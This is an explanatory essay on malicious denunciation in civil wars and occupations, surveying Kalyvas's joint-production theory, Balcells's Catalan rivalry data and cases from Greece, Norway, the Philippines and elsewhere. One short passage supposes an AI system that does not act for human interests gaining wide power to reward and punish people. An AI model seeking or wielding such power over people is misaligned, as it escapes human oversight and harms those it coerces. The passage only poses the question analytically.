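# Malicious denunciation: how civilians use armed actors to settle private feuds

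## What malicious denunciation is

Malicious denunciation is the reporting of a named person, for mainly personal reasons, to an authority or armed group that can punish that person. It happens in civil wars, under foreign occupation and under dictatorships, where armed actors (armies, police forces, militias, rebel groups) rely on what neighbours tell them about one another. The denouncer may want land, office or revenge, and the accusation may be true. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas gave denunciation a central place in his theory of why civilians die in civil wars. Almost all earlier studies of denunciation had dealt with Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

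Kalyvas came across a killing in his fieldwork in Greece that had both private and political elements. During the Second World War occupation, rebels killed a village mayor who had falsely promised to marry a woman. Kalyvas concludes that her brother probably denounced the mayor to the rebels out of malice. As far as anyone knows, the brother had no means of killing the mayor himself. The rebels had their own reason to suspect the mayor, because his office brought him into frequent contact with the occupation authorities, and this may have decided the matter for them. Kalyvas concludes from cases like this one that the people most at risk are those who have personal enemies and also fit a public profile of disloyalty.

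### From grievance to punishment

The mayor's death involved four steps: a grievance, a report, a decision by the armed actor, and a punishment. Such a sequence can stop at any step.

Grievances are common, and most lead to nothing. The anthropologist John Watanabe, whom Kalyvas cites, worked in Chimbal, a Guatemalan town where almost no one died under army occupation, although people died in all the surrounding towns. Many residents said this was because they were good Christian believers who had not denounced one another. They had reason to like this explanation, since it flattered them. If they were right, Chimbal differed from its neighbours in its lack of denunciations rather than a lack of grievances, since people there presumably had quarrels too.

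A report can take almost any form. In Iraq, some people handed American soldiers lists of names at checkpoints and drove off. The procedure was more formal in the Greek villages that Kalyvas studied. The denouncer went to a member of a local committee, or to someone with access to it, and the committee discussed the case. It could forward all, some or none of its cases to the relevant authority, and could even veto the use of violence.

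Events in Ermioni, a Greek town of about 2,200 people, show how much can depend on that decision. In June 1944 the Germans arrested several men there who had been accused of belonging to EAM, the insurgent organisation that had ruled the town since 1943. An assembly of eighty residents met to discuss whether to let the Germans take fifteen local people. To everyone's surprise, it voted by secret ballot to deport more than half of them. A smaller committee then sought advice in the nearby town of Kranidi, where the Germans had just shot six men whom the locals had handed over in much the same way. The committee there advised Ermioni to free all its prisoners, and Ermioni did.

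By the last step, the denouncer no longer controls what happens. An armed actor may jail the accused, shoot him, burn his house, or go much further than the denouncer intended.

### Why armed actors need names

Armies in conventional wars have little use for a villager's opinion of his neighbour, because the enemy wears a uniform and stands across a front line. Irregular war has no front line, and the fighters of at least one side hide among civilians. Kalyvas calls the difficulty of telling them apart the identification problem. He cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 led to any contact with the insurgents. Governments suffer most from this problem because the weaker side is usually the one that hides, but insurgents face a version of it too, because the people who shelter them may also turn them in.

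An armed actor can try to get information without willing civilians. It can study photographs and captured documents, but these are hard to interpret and of limited value in contested areas. It can torture prisoners. Kalyvas reports that opinions on torture vary and that hard evidence is lacking, though many of the writers he cites think it mostly yields false confessions. It can pay regular sources, but they are expensive and, in the countryside, hard to recruit and easy to spot. Kalyvas regards information that people volunteer as the most common source and probably the most effective.

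Armed actors use violence against civilians largely to deter defection, which in this literature means helping the rival side. Selective violence targets particular people for what they are believed to have done. *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2004) defines indiscriminate violence as violence whose victims are chosen for belonging to some group, whatever they did as individuals. The standard example is burning a village because guerrillas passed through it. Indiscriminate violence deters defection poorly because villagers who obey are hardly safer than those who don't, and they have good reason to switch sides if the rival can protect them. Kalyvas makes an exception for cases where one side is overwhelmingly stronger, but otherwise expects armed actors to learn eventually that they have to punish individuals, which requires names.

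Violence can be selective and still hit the wrong person. Rebels who shoot a man because they wrongly believe he informed on them have still targeted him as an individual. Kalyvas found many such killings in Greece, and he argues that they deterred people anyway, because onlookers could seldom be sure that the victim was innocent. If only accurate violence deterred people, false accusations would be useless to armed actors, who would have a much stronger reason to refuse them.

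Denunciation matters where loyalties are hidden or have begun to shift, and how much of it occurs depends heavily on how firmly one side controls the area. In some wars, or phases of wars, nobody needs to denounce anyone. When the Spanish Civil War broke out in July 1936, paramilitary police and local rightists in the town of Fuenmayor dragged thirty labour leaders to the cemetery and shot them. The killers needed no denunciations because everyone already knew who the labour leaders were.

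Kalyvas calls the resulting arrangement, in which civilians supply the names and armed actors supply the force, the "joint production" of violence. The two parties may have different goals.

### Political, malicious and social

Kalyvas sorts denunciations by their main motive. A denunciation is political when the denouncer acts mainly out of loyalty to a cause or an authority. It is still political if he also stands to gain from that side's victory, even if he gains his own survival, so long as he mainly wants to help it win. It is malicious when the main motive is personal and unrelated to the broader cause. The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick, whom Kalyvas quotes on the Soviet Union, lists some of the things people wanted: to disgrace a professional rival, to evict a neighbour from a crowded communal apartment, or to punish a former spouse. Sometimes the denouncer gains only the pleasure of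 seeing someone he hates suffer.

In a footnote Kalyvas adds "social" denunciation, in which someone reports a person for breaking a social norm. He concedes that the boundaries are fluid. In one of his examples, some villages in revolutionary France used denunciation to get rid of a petty thief or a perpetual troublemaker. He counts this as a private grievance that a whole village shared, but it would fit just as well under social denunciation.

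These definitions depend on the word "primarily", which makes some cases hard to classify. When a poor farmer denounces a landowner, the act looks like class politics if any landowner would have done, but Kalyvas suspects that malice also played a part if the farmer singled out this one. Wartime revenge is even harder to classify. The Germans in Greece learned a good deal about the resistance from people whom the partisans had ill-treated, and Kalyvas lists revenge for earlier acts in the war among the sources of malicious denunciation. Another scholar could reasonably say that a man who informs on the partisans because they beat him has taken a side in the war. Any estimate of how common malice is will depend partly on how such people are classified.

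An informer has a regular and often paid relationship with an authority, which can direct him to find things out, whereas a denouncer volunteers what he knows, perhaps once in his life. Denunciation is one form of collaboration, which also includes paying taxes to an armed actor or telling it about its rival's troop movements. Denunciation is riskier than these other forms because it singles out a member of the denouncer's own community, and communities despise people who do that.

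### Malice and falsehood

The motive behind a denunciation, whether spite or loyalty, does not determine whether the accusation is true. Kalyvas illustrates this with a hypothetical marriage. A wife may falsely denounce her adulterous husband as a spy, or she may have known all along that he was a spy and report him only when she learns of the affair. Her motive is the same in both cases, but in the second the armed actor catches a real spy.

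The Norwegian fishing village of Telavåg, near Bergen, is the best-known case of a malicious denunciation that was true. During the German occupation, refugees left the village for Shetland and agents from Britain landed there. Kalyvas, drawing on a Norwegian history from 1973, writes that the Germans got correct information about the agents from a woman who had not received her share of the coffee and other goods they brought in. Magnus Olofsson's *Tragedin i Telavåg* (*Populär Historia*, 2016) gives a different account, in which a villager resented a boat deal he had made with Laurits Telle, who helped organise the crossings, and took revenge by reporting that Telle kept an illegal radio at home. A plainclothes officer of the Norwegian Nazi state police came to investigate. The villagers took him for another man hoping to escape, and he left knowing that Telle arranged crossings and had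 two mysterious guests in the house.

The accounts disagree about who talked and why, but in both a petty grudge led the police to something real. Olofsson's version fits the definition better because the villager named a man, whereas a report that agents pass through a village is closer to military intelligence.

The guests were Norwegian soldiers on a secret mission. When German security police came for them on 26 April 1942, two of the Germans and one of the agents died in the shooting, according to the North Sea Traffic Museum's *The Telavåg Exhibition*. Josef Terboven, who ruled Norway for Germany, then had the village destroyed. *Telavåg* (Raundalen, 2009), a psychologist's article on the children who lived through it, records that the Germans sent 72 men to the Sachsenhausen concentration camp, that 31 of them died, and that the women and children spent more than two years as prisoners.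 Whoever complained about the coffee, or the boat, can hardly have expected the Germans to punish everyone in the village for information about a few people.

The table sets motive against truth, with an example for each combination.

| | True accusation | False accusation |
|---|---|---|
| **Political motive** | A student working for the Vietcong denounces his "friends" because he sees them as the enemy | A Basque village treats a man as an informer on the strength of "facts" that turn out to be wrong |
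| **Malicious motive** | A villager with a grudge puts the police on the trail of the agents in Telavåg | An Iraqi tells American soldiers that the man who stole his cow is an al-Qaeda leader |

The examples in the bottom row are better established than those in the top row. Todd Brown, an American captain in Iraq, described tips like the one about the cow as a familiar nuisance, and his unit named them after a television show on which guests aired family quarrels. The student described his own motive, but Kalyvas does not record whether his friends had done what he accused them of. In the Basque case, the anthropologist Joseba Zulaika established that the charges were false. The case's placement is tentative because the villagers' conviction is inferred from the absence of any reported private quarrel.

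The mayor's case is hard to classify because his dealings with the occupation authorities were real but also part of his job. If the brother told the rebels that the mayor met regularly with the occupiers, he was telling the truth, but if he said that the mayor was betraying people to them, he may have been lying. Someone with a grudge can denounce a person by selecting true facts as well as by inventing false ones, so an armed actor that confirms the facts still doesn't know why it was told them.

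### Three explanations and a question about AI

Kalyvas (2003), in *The Ontology of "Political Violence"*, contrasts two old ways of reading civil war. In the first, which goes back to Thucydides and Hobbes, authority collapses and private motives of every sort take over. In the second, which he associates with the German jurist Carl Schmitt, people become personal enemies because their groups are already political enemies. Kalyvas rejects the choice between them and examines how the master cleavage, the division by which a war is publicly known, interacts with local quarrels that may have little to do with it.

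The disagreement leads to three competing explanations of denunciation. The first is that civilians use armed actors as weapons in private disputes, and put political labels on their enemies so that the armed actors will listen. The second is that denouncers mostly do take sides, out of loyalty or because of what the other side did to them during the war. The third is that armed actors' quotas, rewards and demand for names lead people to denounce others when they would otherwise have kept quiet.

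Which of these is right also matters for a question about artificial intelligence. If an AI system that did not act for human interests gained the power to reward and punish people over a wide area, would people side with it mainly to turn that power on their rivals? No such system has existed, so there is only argument and indirect evidence to go on, and much of that evidence comes from places like Ermioni and Telavåg.

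## The case that civilians use armed actors for private ends

Writers since Thucydides have noticed that people use civil wars to settle scores. Kalyvas went further in 2003, arguing that local and private quarrels often decide which side people join and who the victims are, even when those quarrels have little to do with what the war is supposed to be about. The historian Jan Gross, in *Revolution from abroad*, made a related argument about the Soviet occupation of eastern Poland in 1939. Sheila Fitzpatrick and Robert Gellately made another about the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany, where people had a single state to report to rather than two warring sides.

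### How a quarrel joins a war

The argument begins with conflicts that predate the war. Kalyvas gives the example of a town in northern Spain where two doctors competed in the early 1930s to become the official town doctor, a post that came with a lucrative practice guaranteed by the state. Many families took sides. As the Spanish Republic neared its end, the dispute took on a national political colouring, and people there often describe it today as one between liberals and conservatives. But most residents who spoke to a researcher agreed that the basic issues had been local and personal.

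An armed actor that arrives in such a town needs recruits, supplies and information. It can try to win the residents over to its cause, or it can frighten them. Kalyvas adds a third option, which he calls alliance. The armed actor backs one side in a local dispute, and that side works for it in return.

Outsiders have no reason to care who becomes town doctor, so local people have to describe their quarrel in terms outsiders do care about, those of the master cleavage. In 2002 the governor of Khost province in Afghanistan complained that tribes were calling their rivals al-Qaeda so that the American-led coalition would bomb them. The label may be all the outsider ever learns about the dispute. Jonathan Spencer, an anthropologist who studied village politics in Sri Lanka, wrote that villagers more often "had ended up in different parties because they were enemies" than had become enemies through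 party loyalty.

The resulting violence serves both parties to the alliance. In a footnote, Kalyvas imagines a village with two factions. Rebels arrive, usually through local go-betweens, and mobilise the first faction, which uses their backing to take resources from the second. Later the army drives the rebels out, and the second faction joins the army and denounces the leaders of the first. The accusations are true, so the army learns who worked with the rebels, and the second faction gets rid of its rivals.

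Alliance also helps explain why anyone takes the risk of joining a rebellion when people who stay at home will share in the benefits of victory. An armed actor can offer its local allies force against a particular enemy, which people who stay at home don't get. Kalyvas therefore treats violence as a way to attract supporters as well as to coerce people.

Kalyvas expects the losers of local contests to call in outsiders first. In Sierra Leone, people who had lost a dispute over land or a chieftaincy sometimes sided with the insurgents to get revenge. When the Union army entered Madison County, Alabama, during the American Civil War, one man announced that he would kill his local rival and get soldiers to help him strip and burn the rival's house, explaining that the rival had been "a big fellow for a long time". Kalyvas also suggests that alliance between local people and armed actors matters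 most during a war, especially where the armed actors are too weak to impose control directly. Before the war, in its first stages and after it ends, he expects central organisation and shared political preferences to matter more. He offered these last two ideas as hypotheses because he had no systematic data to test them.

A single case is a poor test of Kalyvas's argument, because people give political reasons for private acts and can easily have both political and private motives. A case supports the argument most when the war's political divisions cannot explain what happened, such as if two rivals stayed enemies through every change of regime, or if a guard singled out the one prisoner who had once crossed him.

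### Land and water

Carlos Rafael Cabarrús studied rural communities in El Salvador, where a left-wing insurgency fought a government allied with the landowners. He found that disputes between peasant families over water and land, and conflicts over local power, led to violence because the families tried to settle them through their political groups. He also found that conflicts between kin groups split political factions. Class can't explain who opposed whom in these conflicts, because peasants were fighting other peasants, though most outsiders understood the war as a class war. Families could also easily use false accusations against their enemies. According to Kalyvas (2006), in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, government forces in El Salvador seldom investigated accusations, and a false one was often enough to get a person killed.

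David Stoll, an anthropologist who worked in the Ixil country of highland Guatemala, noticed something similar there. Once guerrillas became part of local life, neighbours who thought they had done badly in the distribution of land had new ways to retaliate. One guerrilla told him that she had joined to avoid being killed by *envidia*, or envy, by which she meant that a personal enemy might denounce her to the army. If she was telling the truth, she became a real rebel because she feared a malicious denunciation, and her allegiance alone would not have revealed that motive.

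The Maoist rebels of Shining Path lost their local support in the Canipaco valley of central Peru after they took sides in a land dispute. They had enjoyed what one historian calls a kind of honeymoon with the valley's people. Then two communities quarrelled over how to divide land that large estates had once taken from them, and armed Shining Path members joined one community in a mass confrontation with a confederation of its rivals. The rivals captured two of the Shining Path members and handed them over to the authorities in the city of Huancayo. Shining Path retaliated by kidnapping and killing thirteen peasant leaders. Until the confrontation, neither side's view of Maoism seems to have mattered much. The killings gave the rival communities reason to hate Shining Path, so anyone who informed on the rebels afterwards could have been acting as much out of wartime revenge as over land.

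For Rwanda, Kalyvas relies on two well-known books about the 1994 genocide, in which Hutu extremists set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Alison Des Forges reports that neighbours who coveted a Hutu family's wealth denounced them as Tutsi, and the family died as a result. Ethnic hatred made the accusation deadly, but it can't explain why anyone made it against Hutus. Gérard Prunier writes that Hutu militiamen used their power to settle private quarrels, and that after the genocide jealous neighbours targeted innocent Hutu villagers for their property. If both are right, greedy neighbours made accusations both before and after power changed hands, choosing whichever ones those in power would act on.

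Kalyvas covers all of this in one footnote, and the passages he quotes mention wealth and property without specifying how much of it was land. Interviewing people imprisoned for genocide would not settle the matter, because a guilty prisoner gains by claiming that his accuser only wanted his fields, and an innocent one may truthfully say the same. Prisoners can describe the quarrels they remember, but their victims are not there to contradict them. Studying prisoners and victims also doesn't show how many land disputes ended without anyone being hurt.

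### Marriage and inheritance

Afonso Gonçalves supported independence for East Timor, which Indonesia then ruled. His niece eloped with a pro-Indonesian militiaman, her family objected, and a feud began. About a year later, in September 1999, militias terrorised the territory after its vote on independence, and members of the militiaman's family came to Gonçalves's house and killed him. Kalyvas, who takes the case from a newspaper report by Seth Mydans, presents the killing as both personal and political.

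The feud may explain why these men came to this house, but Gonçalves might have been killed without it, because his politics alone put him in danger that month. There was also no denunciation, because the family with the grudge had a militiaman of its own and did not need to persuade anyone else to act. The case therefore fits Kalyvas's general argument about private ends better than any claim about informing.

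Some people joined an armed actor over a family quarrel. An anthropologist who wrote about a Greek village heard of a man who became a Communist during the civil war expressly to kill a rival for his father's inheritance. A few pages earlier, she had described the villagers as victims of other people's struggles. Kalyvas quotes both passages to show how a writer can record private motives and still portray villagers as passive victims of outside forces.

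The Soviet Union's most famous denunciation may also have begun with a broken marriage. For decades Soviet schoolchildren learned about Pavlik Morozov, a boy who informed on his father, supposedly a rich peasant and an enemy of the state. His uncles killed him for it in 1932, and Soviet writers held him up as a child who had put the state before his family. In Fitzpatrick's account, which Kalyvas follows, the father chaired the village soviet and had left his wife and children for a younger woman, leaving Pavlik, at thirteen or fourteen, to look after the family. Pavlik may have informed on him out of resentment, or because he was put up to it by his mother, who wanted revenge, or by a cousin who wanted the father's job. All three explanations involve private motives, but little is known about what the boy was thinking.

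### Debt and property

Kemal Pervanić survived Omarska, a camp in Bosnia where Serb guards brutalised Muslim prisoners. He recalled a guard who came in one night to abuse a prisoner who, as a judge, had fined him for a traffic offence in the late 1970s. He also told of Sakib Pervanić, a thirty-two-year-old man from his village. Sakib's father, Mustafa, had let a shopkeeper, Rade Gruban, store cement in his basement. The two men could not agree on the rent, so Mustafa refused to pay for appliances he had bought from Gruban on credit. When Gruban wanted revenge, Mustafa was out of reach in a different camp, and Sakib disappeared instead.

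Omarska is evidence that private motives can matter even where political hatred is strong. The guards' side had already decided, on ethnic grounds, whom to imprison. Kalyvas argues that if this had been purely a conflict between groups, one Muslim prisoner would have been as good a victim as another. But the judge and the debtor's son were singled out from among the prisoners because of who they were as individuals. Someone from Barcelona described the same pattern to him. During the Spanish Civil War, concierges and maids in the city's wealthier districts could turn on the families in their buildings for belonging to the wrong class, but the concierges often chose which families to target according to their own grudges.

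A prisoner can see which man a guard picks but has to guess why. Pervanić knew the village and its debts, so his guess is better than most. But an old quarrel with a judge is easier to remember than an unexplained beating by a stranger, so survivors' stories may make such quarrels look more common than they were.

Property disputes also produced denunciations in the strict sense. After the war in Kosovo, an Albanian woman told American troops that a Serb had kidnapped her during the fighting, and they arrested him. Captain Kevin Lambert said his soldiers then discovered that her family had been trying to force the man to sell them his apartment. The army had no proof either way but decided she had made the story up to get his home. It may have been right, but she could have been telling the truth even if her family wanted the apartment.

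Fitzpatrick and Gellately describe a similar use of the state in their introduction to a 1997 collection of studies of denunciation in Europe. People in Stalin's Soviet Union denounced neighbours as class enemies to get their apartments, and people in Nazi Germany denounced Jews for the same purpose and with similar success. Fitzpatrick and Gellately think this happened because both states were exceptionally willing to receive denunciations and act on them, which let any citizen use the power of the secret police against a private enemy. They call such manipulation extremely common in both countries. Historians can partly check this for Germany because some of the Gestapo's files survive.

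Many of the people whom neighbours denounced as Jews were Jewish, so a German who wanted a neighbour's apartment could often get it by making a true report to the police.

### Local office

The historian Alfred McCoy's work on the Philippines is Kalyvas's best evidence for his argument, because McCoy could follow the same rivals through several changes of government. Between 1941 and 1946 the Western Visayas, a group of islands in the centre of the country, went from an American-sponsored Commonwealth to a Japanese military administration and then to national independence. Provincial and municipal politicians carried on the same factional fights throughout. They adapted quickly to each new regime and tried to use its resources against their opponents.

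McCoy studied the killings of eight prominent men in Iloilo province in 1942, the first year of the Japanese occupation. All eight killings stemmed from pre-war elections in which rival factions had fought for mayoralties and council seats. In most cases the opposing faction leaders had been personal rivals for ten years or more, and they were usually neighbours on the same town square. A reader who knew only the date and place would probably have attributed the deaths to a struggle between guerrillas and collaborators.

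Two of the factions were split about evenly between the resistance and the Japanese-sponsored government. Members of the same faction cooperated closely even when they were on opposite sides of the war, while members of different factions fought each other bitterly inside both the resistance and the government. Loyalty to Japan or the United States cannot easily explain why a guerrilla would help a collaborator against another guerrilla.

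Elmer Lear found that on the island of Leyte, the Japanese drafted the winners of the last election into serving them, while the guerrillas recruited from the faction that had lost. If the losing faction had won the election, its members would presumably have served the Japanese, and their rivals would have joined the guerrillas.

McCoy's evidence is strong for men like these, but it does not show that ordinary victims died for similar reasons. These men were prominent local politicians, and a study of such men's murders is likely to find local political motives. It is also debatable whether those motives count as private. A contest for mayor has nothing to do with the Japanese occupation, which is why Kalyvas can use it as evidence, but it is still a kind of politics, and a faction leader who denounces his opponent may sincerely believe the town would be better off without him.

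In Guatemala the same kind of rivalry led local people to call in both sides. Stoll found that the guerrillas' first collaborators among the Ixil, a Maya people, were prominent men from the town of San Juan Cotzal. They were fairly prosperous merchants and labour contractors who wanted help in the town's bitter political feuds, whereas rebel strategists had apparently expected poor seasonal plantation labourers. Once these men had brought in the guerrillas, their opponents, who had disgraced themselves in office and were losing elections, could denounce them to the army. Because the accusation was at least partly true, it gave the opponents a useful way to regain the power they could not win back through elections.

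### Private quarrels and the total state

Gross's study of the 1939 Soviet occupation of eastern Poland, now western Ukraine and western Belarus, extends the argument to a place where one power had full control. He drew on hundreds of first-hand accounts. The violence looked ethnic, religious and national, but he was struck by how intimate it was. Victims and killers usually knew each other, and survivors could still name the killers years later.

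Gross described a change in government under Soviet occupation that Kalyvas sums up as the "privatization of the state". The new rulers handed power to local people, who used it to avenge old wrongs, feed themselves or get rich. Gross compares this to a franchise, in which someone runs a business for his own profit under a larger company's name. Soviet officials encouraged accusations, and they searched homes and arrested people directly in response to denunciations by neighbours with grudges. A man who used his new position against an old enemy was still doing his job, because the state wanted him to arrest people. The occupiers established their authority largely by letting local people pursue their own interests.

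States that tried to make everything political ended up serving private quarrels. By claiming authority over class background, family life and casual remarks, they turned almost any grievance into a possible accusation. Where the law treats only a few acts as political crimes, a person angry about a shared kitchen or an unfair division of housework has nothing to report. Jung Chang gives an example in her history of her family in Communist China. The Party had urged everyone to speak up about oppression and exploitation. Her great-uncle's wife, who had long resented doing the hard work of the household while Chang's grandmother ran it, denounced the grandmother. She did not have to invent much, because the way the two women divided the housework could count as exploitation under the Party's own definition.

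People in such states may also have had few other ways to get what they wanted. The historian François-Xavier Nérard, whom Kalyvas cites, sees denunciation under authoritarian rule as partly a form of social protest that people turn to when other channels are closed. On that view, some people reported an official or a neighbour where people elsewhere would have gone to court or written to a newspaper.

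Gross's evidence has the same weakness as Pervanić's. People who saw a neighbour arrive with the police knew who had come for them, but often had to infer why. His account also gives the state a large part, since Soviet officials asked for accusations and acted on them. Had they not, many of the same neighbours might have disliked each other without consequence.

### What Kalyvas does not claim

A feud can help explain who dies once violence is under way, but it rarely explains why the violence started. Kalyvas rejects the idea that civil wars are nothing more than feuds on a large scale. In most places, people have local conflicts and private grudges without killing each other, because the state punishes violence and communities have ways of managing tension. Even during the Guatemalan civil war, Watanabe found plenty of personal disputes in Chimbal, where almost no one died. Two researchers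 who studied killings in another Guatemalan town, San Pedro la Laguna, blamed the army's recruitment of local agents rather than the town's old divisions.

Kalyvas also denies that private violence in civil war is random. Armed actors have their own aims, so whether a private quarrel turns deadly depends partly on whether it is useful to them.

This leaves open whether civilians are using the armed actors or being used by them. Nicholas Gage wrote a book about his mother's execution by Communist guerrillas during the Greek Civil War. His family blamed the neighbours who had whispered to the security police and testified at her trial, and had never much blamed the guerrillas, whom they thought of as something like a plague. Gage went back to find out whether the villagers had caused her death, or whether the guerrillas had wanted her dead for political reasons and exploited the villagers'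 jealousy and fear. Kalyvas treats this question as a puzzle that runs through the whole subject. His idea of joint production allows for both answers, which is realistic but makes the idea hard to refute with any single case.

Some scholars doubt that private and political motives can be separated at all. Robert Cribb, a historian of the Indonesian massacres of 1965 and 1966, argued that even killings over private grudges were political there, because almost everything in Indonesia was by then. Kalyvas accepts that a person's envy may be a small part of the class struggle, and that the class struggle may be an excuse for envy, but he still thinks it possible and useful to tell private and political motives apart. The factions McCoy described in Iloilo suggest that Kalyvas is right at least some of the time, since a researcher who had treated every killing there as part of the struggle over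 the occupation would have missed what connected them.

Kalyvas wrote in 2003 that his evidence could only be anecdotal, because no one had systematically studied civil wars at the local level or measured local divisions. He thought it impossible to say how much local conflicts mattered compared with other causes, either within a war or between wars, and he described allegiance and violence as "often (though not always)" the result of older local rivalries. He found such rivalries mentioned in almost every close description of a civil war that he read. But anthropologists and local historians go to villages to study local life, and someone who spends a year in a village will hear about its feuds. National leaders and later historians tend to err in the other direction, by fitting every death into the official story of the war, so neither kind of source gives a reliable count.

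He called for research that would provide one, and by 2012 there was enough new work on civil war violence for Kalyvas (2012) to review its advances in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*. But better records of who died, and where, still do not show why someone denounced a neighbour. In his 2006 book, Kalyvas had already built a theory that he called "agnostic" about motives. He based its predictions on the risks that denouncers run, above all the danger that the victim's family will take revenge through the other side, so the predictions could hold even if most denouncers were sincere partisans.

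## The case that denunciation follows political loyalty and wartime revenge

A denouncer who calls a neighbour an enemy of the cause may believe it. By the time a civil war starts, parties and unions have often spent years organising people against one another, and someone who voted for a rival party becomes someone who might help the enemy take the town. A person can report such a neighbour without any quarrel over land or marriage. A personal motive may also come from the war itself, as when a denouncer wants revenge for a brother whom one of the armed actors shot.

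Some of Kalyvas's material fits this view well. A Sinn Féin councillor in Coalisland, an almost entirely nationalist town in Northern Ireland, complained that Ulster Defence Regiment soldiers from nearby Coagh who patrolled the town searched schoolbags, read private letters and could count the money in a person's pocket, even if the soldier was a next-door neighbour. The councillor was a partisan, but without the conflict no neighbour would have had the power to do any of this. Kalyvas also notes that in Peru, Shining Path columns appointed new village leaders and then moved on. Villagers who resented these leaders became the army's first peasant allies, and the rebels called them *soplones*, or informers.

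On this view, Kalyvas misclassifies many people when he treats wartime revenge as malice, because they would have no grudge if the war had not come to their village.

### Killings behind the lines in Spain

The most developed version of the political argument comes from Spain. *Rivalry and Revenge* (2017), by the political scientist Laia Balcells, begins with La Cerdanya, a region of northern Catalonia on the French border. Republican forces held it for nearly the whole civil war, and from July 1936 to May 1937 anarchist militiamen under a single leader, Antonio Martín, patrolled it. They executed more than thirty people in Puigcerdà, the county town, but only three in Bellver de Cerdanya, the second-largest place in the county. They executed four in Das, a village of 200 people, and nobody in Llívia, which was about the same size and about as far from Puigcerdà.

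Nobody was fighting in La Cerdanya and Franco's Nationalists had no troops there, so a contest for territory cannot explain these killings. Indiscipline also cannot explain the differences between the towns, because the same men patrolled all of them.

Balcells argues that the actions of local people explain the difference. In Puigcerdà, politicians and other residents told the militiamen where to find right-wingers and did not try to stop the executions. Members of the town council arrested some of the victims. In Bellver, the local authorities confronted the anarchists and limited what they could do. Balcells traces the contrast to the national election of February 1936, which the Left won narrowly in Puigcerdà and easily in Bellver.

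Her explanation is that local politicians in a secure area think about who will run the town after the war. Killing opponents has drawbacks, so they want it only where it could affect who holds power. A party with overwhelming support doesn't need to kill opponents, and a small minority would have to kill too many. Where the two sides are almost equal, removing a few opponents can give one side a majority, so politicians there have the most reason to help a militia find them.

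Balcells limits the argument to wars in which parties had already mobilised people before the fighting, because otherwise an armed actor has little reason to see civilians in its own territory as a threat. The argument also applies only away from the front. Near the front, she expects local supporters of an armed actor to help it hunt down defectors whatever the local balance of votes, because they want their side to hold the area. Finally, she limits the argument to what she calls direct violence, carried out with small weapons such as rifles and machetes, since an air force can bomb a town without help from civilians.

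These limits also explain part of her disagreement with earlier research. In a working paper also called *Rivalry and Revenge*, she argued that scholars had stressed territory and the character of armed groups because they had mostly studied irregular wars. Spain's war was conventional, and Daniel Krcmaric explains in a note on her book that each side in such a war has almost complete control over the civilians behind its lines.

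Her measure of rivalry uses the votes of February 1936. Herreros and Domenech (2018), in *Pre-war Grievances and Violence Against Civilians in Civil Wars*, give the formula:

competition = 1 − (left share − right share)²

A town that split evenly scores 1, one that split 60 to 40 scores 0.96, and one that split 90 to 10 scores 0.36. The index is therefore almost the same for even and fairly close results, but drops quickly as one side comes to dominate.

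Balcells tested the argument on all 1,062 municipalities of Catalonia in a 2010 article with the same title as the book. Direct violence against civilians rose as the pre-war vote approached an even split. Herreros and Domenech, who were studying a different cause, included her index in their model of killings in Catalonia and found it was the most important variable. They also found less killing where the Right had won more votes, which is hard to explain if militias killed more people wherever they had more enemies. Balcells later collected data from Côte d'Ivoire, including the neighbourhoods of Abidjan. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Dynamics of Violence in Conventional Civil Wars*, a summary of her research, describes the results as broadly consistent with those from Spain, although the Ivorian war was ethnic rather than ideological.

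The pattern is good evidence that local politics affected how many people died, but weaker evidence about denunciation, because Balcells, Herreros and Domenech all counted killings, not reports. Bellver may have had as many willing denouncers as Puigcerdà but a council that stood up to the militia. It is also unclear how far the politicians in Balcells's theory act out of loyalty. A councillor who helps a militia find his opponents so that his party will keep the town hall is pursuing power, much like the faction leaders in Iloilo. Balcells calls this politics, but a defender of the private-ends view could call it a dispute over local office.

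### The second round

As the Spanish Civil War went on, it gave people new reasons to collaborate. In the towns Franco's forces conquered, the Left had killed some residents' relatives and friends. Balcells argues that these residents helped the new authorities out of revenge, so the Francoists killed more people where the Left had killed more. She expects rivalry to matter most early in a war and revenge to matter more later.

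The Catalan data fit this sequence. Balcells found that later levels of violence correlated highly with initial levels, and that factors arising from the war itself explained more of the violence after the first round of killing.

This is the best statistical support for the claim that wars create their own personal motives, but an old feud could produce the same correlation. Suppose two families in a town had hated each other since the 1890s. One might have used the anarchists against the other in 1936, and the survivors might have used the Francoists to retaliate in 1939. The town would have been violent in both years because of a feud that predated the war. It would look the same in town-level totals as a town where people got on fairly well until the militia arrived.

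### Evictions and killings

Herreros and Domenech studied a grievance that predated the war but had already become a political issue. They thought researchers had dismissed pre-war grievances too quickly. In their view, such grievances may lead to killing if parties or unions have recently mobilised people around them and the state then loses its ability to punish violence.

Catalonia's vineyards met both conditions. Sharecroppers there, known as *rabassaires*, had worked the land under contracts that sometimes went back centuries. In the late nineteenth century the phylloxera blight killed the vines and ended the contracts, and most historians think the new terms were worse. After a 1931 law gave tenants more protection, sharecroppers filed more than 30,000 petitions to revise their contracts, but the courts rejected most of them. In October 1934 the Catalan government proclaimed a Catalan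 state, and the Spanish government suppressed it. Landowners could now get rid of militant sharecroppers, and they evicted about 1,400 in roughly a year. In the village of Collbató, one landowner evicted a man who had worked the same plot for thirty-three years, kept his entire harvest and tore up the vines he had planted.

The military coup of July 1936 failed in Catalonia but brought down much of the state there. Militias and local committees took over, and the sharecroppers' union, the Unió de Rabassaires, had seats on the committees. Herreros and Domenech counted the civilians killed between July and November 1936 in about a thousand municipalities. They excluded Barcelona and victims of anticlerical violence, which they thought had different causes. Their statistical model, designed for counts with many zeros, accounted for population, voting, distance from Barcelona and the strength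 of the anarchist union, among other things. The table gives the number of deaths the model predicts for an otherwise average village.

| | No evictions | Twenty evictions |
|---|---|---|
| No branch of the sharecroppers' union | 1.29 | 2.42 |
| Branch of the sharecroppers' union | 1.87 | 3.55 |

Twenty evictions almost double the predicted number of deaths, though few villages had that many and the average was 1.3. Herreros and Domenech conclude that a union branch magnified the effect of evictions. Twenty evictions do add more predicted deaths in villages with a branch (1.68) than in those without one (1.13), although the proportional increase is about 90 percent in both. Villages with a branch had more killing in general, but these figures are not evidence that the union made evictions much more dangerous.

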